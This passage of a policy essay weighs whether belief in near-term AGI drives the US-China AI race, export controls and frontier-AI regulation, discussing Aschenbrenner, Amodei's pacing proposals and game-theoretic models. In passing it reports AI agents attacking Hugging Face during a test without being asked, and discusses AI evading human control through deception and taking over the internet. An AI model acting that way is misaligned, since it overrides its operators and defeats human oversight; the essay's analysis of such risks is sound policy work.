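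That is still a fair description of the 2025 AI Action Plan, which says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Having the largest ecosystem is different from building the first AGI, and broad benefits fall well short of lasting dominance, so the plan shares the vocabulary of Aschenbrenner's second premise but not its content. Trump is no more specific when he declares that "America is going to win it" in a speech quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a critical post on the EA Forum.

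Two of his officials come closer to the other premises. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused for safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated the trade in the third premise almost exactly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what its operators intend. Arbel and Tokson quote both men. Hegseth was speaking of military systems in general, where imperfect alignment might mean a drone that picks the wrong target. Applied to superintelligence, his reasoning would mean accepting a much larger risk, with no limit on how imperfect the alignment may be.

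### Racing with rules and racing without them

These premises lead some people to want more regulation and others to want less.

Aschenbrenner wants the government to treat superintelligence as its most important defence project and to secure the laboratories against spies, but he also wants the freedom to delay when safety requires it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, asks the military to help win the AGI race while averting the existential risks that the winner would still face. On this view, export controls and safety rules work together, because slowing China widens the American lead and the rules use some of the extra time for testing and security.

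The other policy is to remove rules so that American companies move faster. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. The Action Plan calls for cutting red tape for the same reason.

The two differ mainly on whether the AI itself could harm the country that builds it. If it could, a lead is valuable because it gives the country time to check the AI. Otherwise, checking wastes time. Someone can believe all four premises and still support strict rules at home. The premises justify deregulation only when combined with the belief that the danger from haste is small or that rules would do little to reduce it.

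Aschenbrenner's version of the argument requires the leading government to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner could reply that a government will change its mind when it sees AGI arriving. Perhaps it will, but the safety benefit of his strategy then depends on a future change of policy, while the downsides of racing begin immediately.

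### Export controls

The goal of winning the race supports any rule that slows a rival more than it slows the home country. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a country that wants to reach AGI first should avoid restraining its own frontier development and try to slow its competitors'. Export controls serve the second priority, and they remain the clearest case in which fear of losing the race produced a regulation.

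The October 2022 rules required American firms to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the machinery to make advanced ones. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded by making slower chips for Chinese customers. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those chips too. The Biden administration issued a rule in its last days, in January 2025, that would have capped chip sales to most of the world.

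Trump's administration withdrew the global rule that May, before companies had to comply. Its policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were describing a pattern of repeated loosening, which they take as evidence that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events and finds the same divergence. The forecasts were more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and looser export controls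 are not the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

Whether selling chips to China helps the United States win the race depends on what winning means. If the aim is to reach AGI first, selling China the chips to train it is close to self-defeating. But David Sacks's aim was a world that runs on American technology, and selling chips to China serves that aim. The same administration can therefore cite the race both when it removes a safety rule and when it relaxes export controls on China. An official who shared Aschenbrenner's premises would struggle to defend relaxing those controls. The chip sales are some of the best evidence that belief in a race to AGI does not drive White House policy.

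Aschenbrenner himself had doubts about whether the controls work. He thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough, and estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. Arbel and Tokson add that shortages push Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, and that reasoning models shifted competition towards algorithms, where China can innovate.

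Their article also gives a reason to expect one part of the controls, the limits on chipmaking machines, to last. They name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, as a technology in which a lead has survived for decades. Unlike methods for training AI, lithography depends on factories, vast investment and skills that nobody has fully written down. If that is right, the limits protect something hard to copy and will probably outlast attempts to keep an algorithm secret.

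### What winning would mean

Critics of the second premise ask what a country would do after it reached AGI first. Arbel and Tokson can think of only three ways to make a military lead permanent. The winner could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten annihilation so credibly that the rival submits. They argue that leaders who intend any of these should tell the public so, instead of describing a race with a finish line.

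Advocates of racing can answer that a country need not use an advantage to benefit from it. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear weapons. In his account, the United States led, offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, and used its lead to set up a nonproliferation regime backed by its military power. The dates don't fit this well. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but its 1946 proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed while that monopoly lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, long after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal, and Moscow was one of its sponsors. The episode shows that a leader may decline to crush its rival, which is reassuring, but the United States obtained an agreement only after losing its monopoly, and did so jointly with that rival.

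It is also unclear whether AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to disable by hacking. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike even by a superintelligence. The advocates' best reply is that nobody can predict the limits of a mind far beyond our own. That is true, but it doesn't justify confidence either that AI would give a decisive advantage or that deterrence would survive.

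Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object more simply that advanced AI might easily dominate a country with today's systems yet fail to dominate one that is a single step behind. If AI advanced through numbered levels, level 30 might overwhelm level 15 without overwhelming level 29. So the premise holds only if the leader is far ahead as well as first. A rival could keep the gap narrow by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging the data centres that train them.

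Advocates of racing argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a small head start into a large gap before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this is also when the leader is most likely to lose control of its systems, and a country that has lost control has no strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman base their whole case on this connection. They argue that the assumptions that make winning decisive, a sudden leap in capability and a system stronger than the world's armies, also make loss of control more likely and more destructive, though they do not say how likely it is.

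Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make war more likely. If China believes that an American project will end its ability to defend itself, it has a reason to attack the project before completion. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to race it. The United States might keep the project secret, which seems impossible at that scale. Or China might believe it could win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no safety margin. Good security doesn't help, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the project.

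Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, think preventive war is less likely than this suggests, because superintelligence is still theoretical, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They expect the danger to grow if one side could see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Their doubt weakens the case against racing, but it also weakens the advocates' claim that the race is real, since a government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction is not racing to build it.

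### The gamble in numbers

Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might rationally race even when it fears losing control. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers the second outcome just as bad as the first, whether China then dominates or loses control, building is the less risky choice.

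The example assumes that an American victory would remove the Chinese danger entirely, which may not be true. Let r be the chance of disaster that racing adds, and d the amount by which racing lowers the chance that China builds AGI first. Racing makes sense only if d is larger than r. If American success cuts China's chance from 20% to zero, d is 20 percentage points and racing makes sense. If spies steal the model and China's chance falls only to 12%, d is 8 points and it doesn't. r should include any added risk of war, and d shrinks if American racing spurs China to speed up. The two disasters may also not be equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as Chinese domination should race only if d is more than twice r.

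Officials may not weigh the risks that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a spirit of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Nobody knows the values of r and d, so the calculation can't settle whether to race. But it does show that fear of China is not enough to justify racing, because an advocate also has to show that racing would substantially reduce the chance of a Chinese victory.

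The choice also depends on what the rival is expected to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. Mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side and mutual racing 2, while a country that races alone gets 4 and one that holds back alone gets 0. They then change the numbers three times:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
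|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side does best by holding back if the other holds back (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) and by racing if the other races (1 rather than 0). Katzke and Futerman reach the same structure with different numbers.

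The result depends almost entirely on the final change. In the third row, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. An advocate of racing could accept everything these critics say about risk and decisive advantage, reject their hopes for cooperation, and still favor racing. The critics could have made a stronger case. They lower the value of mutual racing because racing is dangerous, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If they reduced the 3 in the second column to account for that risk, restraint would be the better response to restraint, even without any gains from cooperation.

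Even in a trust dilemma, a government has to judge how likely the other side is to hold back. With the numbers in the last row, restraint is the better choice if that chance is above one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is one in nine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the figures beyond their ranking, so neither threshold is an estimate. But an advocate who says that China can't be trusted is making a claim about how likely China is to hold back, and inspection or credible penalties could change that likelihood.

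### Whether a pause could bind both sides

The fourth premise is true of an unconditional pause, but few of the critics propose one. They want each side to stop on condition that the other does, with some means of checking. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise look to national self-interest, rather than goodwill, as a route to a moratorium on superintelligence. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung co-wrote two of them and helped edit the one by Roussel and colleagues.

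Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance because they expect a superintelligence project to be very different from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Events since they wrote in December 2024 make that doubtful. The systems that now speed up AI research at companies such as Anthropic are closely related to the models those companies sell, and the two share data centres and staff, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from a commercial one.

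The other critics also concede that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so counting chips and data centres will become less informative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think large clusters will stay necessary at the frontier for now. The falling need for computing power gives some force to Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden breakout, though more against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years. A pause of that length would still be worth having if researchers used the time to work on safety.

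Advocates of racing say that researchers learn to control powerful AI by working on it, so slowing development also slows safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but argue that faster development leaves less time to study each one. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with a model before its successor replaces it, and they know less when they reach each dangerous level. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also of little use to a developer that can't stop when a test goes badly. And some safety measures, such as legislation or an agreement with China, don't happen faster when models improve.

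Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative between a treaty and a race, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would deter the other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but can't tell whether it would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than a race would. The proposal works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence is decisive or extremely dangerous.

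Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about alignment, which they can do without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a country determined to win the race has reason to share alignment research, provided that the research does not also help the rival build more capable systems. Much of it probably does, since a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful both commercially and militarily.

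### Power at home

Advocates of racing usually say they want to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman answer that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also let the few people who controlled it dominate their own. Aschenbrenner's description of a dictatorship without coups or uprisings applies to any government with the same machines. He hopes the "wisdom of the Framers", meaning the American constitution's checks and balances, will hold. But those checks work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and he himself argues that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

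Someone could try to build the refusal into the AI itself. Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Deciding what those principles are, and who may change them, would take time and public debate, and a race allows less of both because it rewards speed and secrecy. The advocate can still reply that an American system under weak democratic control is better than a Chinese one under none, and if the third premise holds, that may be right. But this is a much smaller promise than the survival of freedom, and it means that winning has to include oversight of the American project.

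## The case that belief in AGI is what produced regulation

Aschenbrenner wanted strict rules as a means of winning. Other people who expect AGI soon want them because they fear the technology no matter who builds it. This second group deserves much of the credit for the duties that governments have placed specifically on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Someone who sees AI as just another product will ask for the rules that govern products, such as privacy law and liability for defects. The main reason to make a company report a training run before it has anything to sell is the belief that the next model may be dangerous in ways the last one wasn't.

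### From one sentence to an executive order

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it along with hundreds of researchers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had met the three executives six days earlier, and his government announced a summit on AI safety eight days after the statement.

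The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Abiri fairly complains that the declaration committed them only to meet again. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced that week mattered more, because they gave each government staff who could test advanced models. But the institutes relied on companies' consent and could not block a release. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025 but kept them running.

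President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit, did impose duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers report large training runs, the security around the resulting models and the results of safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need just under four months to do that many. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

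The order gave three examples of what a dangerous model might do: help amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; carry out powerful cyberattacks; or evade human control through deception. The last is the classic fear about AGI, but a person can worry about the other two without expecting AGI. The EU had also proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before AGI was a common subject in government. Belief in AGI therefore better explains why these rules tie duties to the scale of training than why governments regulate AI at all.

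President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The threshold survived him, since California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

### Money and staff

Philanthropic funding helped bring some of the people behind these policies into government. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, worked for the National Security Commission on AI and then in the White House before he became head of RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's order.

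That report is the most direct evidence that people worried about AGI wrote a binding rule. The fellowships are weaker evidence, because a job in a congressional office doesn't guarantee influence, and in November 2026 Amodei was still sketching what a federal law on frontier AI might contain. The network also complicates the claim about democracy. Biden's order gave the government more knowledge of what companies were doing, but a small group with one main funder had unusual influence over the order, and few voters knew the group existed.

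### What the employees asked for

Staff at AI companies had appealed for oversight before. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, The Hill reported. The next year, more than 50,000 people signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

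The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, were people inside the companies, including senior leaders. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whose names are withheld from the public. Willison's weblog gives a later total of 1,324. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signers. Fortune (2026) adds OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao.

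The letter Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers warn that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter explicitly links expecting AGI to wanting public control, since the request would make little sense without the forecast.

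But the letter is only a request for the means to slow down, and it leaves open whether anyone should use them. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, went further and described a version of pausing in which the law would require developers to test their models and stop work if they found dangerous capabilities. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

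### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went from asking for the option to saying that the industry should use it. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

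His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
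3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

On the second step, Amodei holds that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because those projects would otherwise overtake them (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore pairs pacing with tighter limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and the copying of models, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years. For the third step, he would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps work up to a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He asks companies to act in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

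Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Trump called the proposal a "sick conspiracy" against AI, Mint reports.

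Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown, arguing that each company already has reasons to be careful because customers avoid agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had held back its Muse model for several months on safety grounds without asking rivals to do the same. A month earlier, in an essay quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he had claimed that any policy delaying American models by even one month could seriously endanger the country's lead. Since Meta chose to wait several months, it is hard to see why a one-month delay required by law would be so dangerous, unless the danger is that a law would delay every American company at once.

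By October Meta's models had caught up with the leaders. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that this ended any hope of pacing AI development, because coordination fails when one party won't comply. That is a serious problem for a voluntary agreement but not for a law, which doesn't require Meta's consent.

### From appeals to proposed laws

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, with severe-risk evaluations, transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint presents as a list obligations that are really a sequence, and doesn't state the prerequisites. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

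Amodei had also proposed mandatory testing in June, and on 30 November he outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

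The AI Futures Project found the waiting period too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which by the same model would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants development to stop. Still, the people in this debate with the shortest timelines are asking for the strictest rules, as one would expect if belief in near-term AGI leads to regulation.

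### Whether the rules serve the companies that ask for them

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is leading the race and preparing to go public. PitchBook analysts quoted in Mint say that audits and slower development would raise barriers for start-ups that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

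According to BestHub's summary, Anthropic's June proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Few start-ups come near those figures, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether similar exemptions in state laws spare them the regulatory burden. Anthropic also says it has never sought a ban on open-weight models. Large developers just behind the leaders probably have the most to lose, because limiting how fast everyone can advance tends to keep the leaders ahead.

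The legal details are stronger evidence against the charge. A company that wanted convenient rules would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect it from lawsuits if it complied. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead says that federal law should mainly be a floor that leaves states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should be no defence against liability. The AI Futures Project has no AI models to sell, and it wants stricter versions of the same rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety work and publish nearly everything that work produces, which no company would propose for its own advantage.

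OpenAI is harder to defend. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", according to Transformer. OpenAI's leaders call for national rules while one of them finances candidates on the other side, and the company has not shown which side it would choose.

Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine the banks. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices, with the same skills as its engineers but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. Mowshowitz supports the scheme but reports that companies have already given less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei later proposed making access compulsory, which would address the refusals, but he left open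 who would pay the evaluators.

### What happens to present harms

Another objection is that rules for future systems place little burden on companies today. The forum post *AGI Hype* explains why that might suit them. If AGI arrives, nobody can predict how any policy will affect their profits. If it doesn't, a government that spent its effort on AGI will have largely neglected copyright, transparency and concentrated power, leaving the companies free to profit from ordinary AI.

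Concern about future models did not crowd out rules on current AI in Biden's order, which is the best test case. The order set the 10^26 threshold, but it also led the White House budget office to tell federal agencies in March 2024 to put safeguards on AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. A reader who replied to *AGI Hype* argues that many present harms work in much the same way as the dangers people fear from AGI, so rules against one may help with the other.

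The objection has more force when people have to trade some regulations for others. Mowshowitz rejects any broad federal override of state laws on frontier models but is open to overriding those on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, which he considers ordinary regulatory questions. Parents and victims of deepfakes may not consider them ordinary. If Congress ever overrides these other state laws in exchange for a frontier safety law, the critics will have been right about that bargain.

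### The same people and the race with China

Many of the people who wanted these rules also told Washington that it was racing China. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), traces the 2022 export controls to some of the same officials and think tanks. Amodei's 2024 essay urged democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. Once officials believed in the race, others could use it to argue against the rest of the programme. When Trump revoked Biden's order, David Sacks defended the decision by saying that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

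Nothing in the record fully answers this charge, and Amodei's plan has the same problem. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Someone who opposes any pacing need only claim that America's lead is too small to give up any of it.

How much regulation the American lead allows is partly an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy, so the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. If that is right, someone can accept Amodei's condition and still support much more regulation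 than the United States has. Lifland thinks even this would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe may take many years, longer than any American lead. He would have the United States pause first, then press China for a deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

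## The case that ordinary profit and rivalry explain the race

Profit and rivalry could explain the race more simply than belief in AGI does, though everyone in the debate so far has assumed that this belief changes what companies and governments do. Companies hurry because the first to sell a good product wins customers, and they resist rules because rules cost money. Governments want stronger economies and armed forces than their rivals have. If these motives are enough to drive the race, persuading everyone that AGI is fifty years away would change it little.

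That is really two claims, one about opposition to rules and one about the speed of development. The evidence for the first is better.

### The race argument without AGI

Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. According to the U.S. Senate record, he favoured special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition in the same answer, so he wasn't opposing every rule. He had also prepared a similar argument on monopoly. Barr's *Facebook's China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg's Hearing Notes* describes a photograph of the notes Zuckerberg left on the table, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

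The argument had some basis. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reports that the Chinese face-recognition company SenseTime had just raised $600 million, and that another, Face++, had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer-vision contest the year before. But Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* attributes much of the Chinese lead to the government's use of the technology for public surveillance. Looser privacy rules would not have given Facebook a customer like that. Facebook voluntarily shut down its face-recognition system in 2021.

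Military suppliers also did not need AGI, because a drone that identifies targets better is worth having next year, whatever happens with AGI later. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, according to Transformer, and the software company Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

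The Trump White House of 2025 is the most important example, because it was cutting rules. Krishnan said of winning the race that "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world's users who rely on American chips, models and applications (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). Sacks said in Pittsburgh that if American companies had, say, 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won" (Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*). MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* quotes remarks in which the 80% is a share of the world's computing power, not of the market.

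Krishnan suggested measuring the race by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but Axios points out that nobody can easily do this for Chinese systems. The five-year mark was a date for measuring results, and the competition would continue after it. A race for market share can therefore justify dropping rules indefinitely, whereas a race to AGI has an end, after which that excuse should expire.

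Krishnan wanted light regulation even though he thought AGI was remote. He dismissed imminent AGI after OpenAI's disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, replied that the model was in line with the existing trend and that one weak launch could not disprove AGI within a few years. He allowed that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within about a year. Events since have favoured Mowshowitz, but the example doesn't depend on who was right.

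These cases can't show that the belief adds nothing, since a senator who expects AGI may find the same argument more persuasive.

### Altman's pitch of 2017

Altman's 2017 appeal for public money to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" looks at first like pure salesmanship. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies found no evidence that the project existed. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, so it had good reason to seek public money.

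But if it was a sales pitch, as one official decided, Altman exaggerated the threat from China. He had no need to exaggerate his interest in AGI, because he wanted the money to build it. The episode is therefore good evidence that people use the race with China to raise funds, but it does little to show that belief in AGI has no effect.

Aschenbrenner's financial motives are just as hard to separate from his beliefs. Shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He profits if other people believe his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed it would have made the same investments.

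### Competition and carelessness

Companies can neglect safety for ordinary commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a standard market failure in which a company has less reason to prevent harm from its product when that harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, because the company doesn't pay for it. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

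Drug companies also compete fiercely and lose sales when a product is delayed, yet they rarely race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who reject drugs without adequate safety tests, to lawsuits, and to doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a good record. AI companies face few such checks, and their customers struggle to judge whether a model is safe. The paper compares AI companies with financial firms that adopted algorithmic trading. Speed was so profitable that these firms deployed their programs before markets had adequate circuit breakers, and this contributed to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. The profits gave them reason to hurry even if they didn't believe that the first firm to automate would dominate the market permanently.

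Arbel and Tokson think competition would do less damage if government policy were not based on the idea of a race. They expect that companies would then take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. In their view the idea of a race either puts real pressure on companies or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If it is only an alibi, the profit explanation is right, and a company that lost the excuse would look for another. The practical response would then be liability and mandatory testing rather than an argument about when AGI will arrive.

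### Revenue, capital spending and funding

A few years ago, AI companies' sales were tiny compared with the sums that investors and technology companies were committing, but that is no longer true. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

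Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The new valuation is roughly twenty times OpenAI's reported revenue. That is expensive, but investors have paid equally high multiples for software companies that were growing more slowly.

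A rough calculation shows how much the sales would have to grow. Suppose that what the four companies buy in 2026 lasts five years, and that they want a 10% return each year on the money still tied up in it. The $725 billion must then bring in:

- $145 billion a year to replace what wears out
- about $36 billion a year as a return, since on average half the money is still tied up

That makes about $180 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion before those costs. If their combined revenue tripled and half of it remained after those costs, it would cover the bill for 2026, but not the bills for 2025 and 2027 as well.

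This comparison is rough, and it could be off in either direction. The four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and cloud services, and they sell AI of their own. On the other hand, chips may be obsolete in less than five years. But OpenAI's revenue appears to have more than tripled since 2025, so an investor could justify much of the 2026 spending by expecting another year or two of rapid growth. The investor would have to believe that AI will be extremely useful to businesses, but wouldn't have to believe in AGI.

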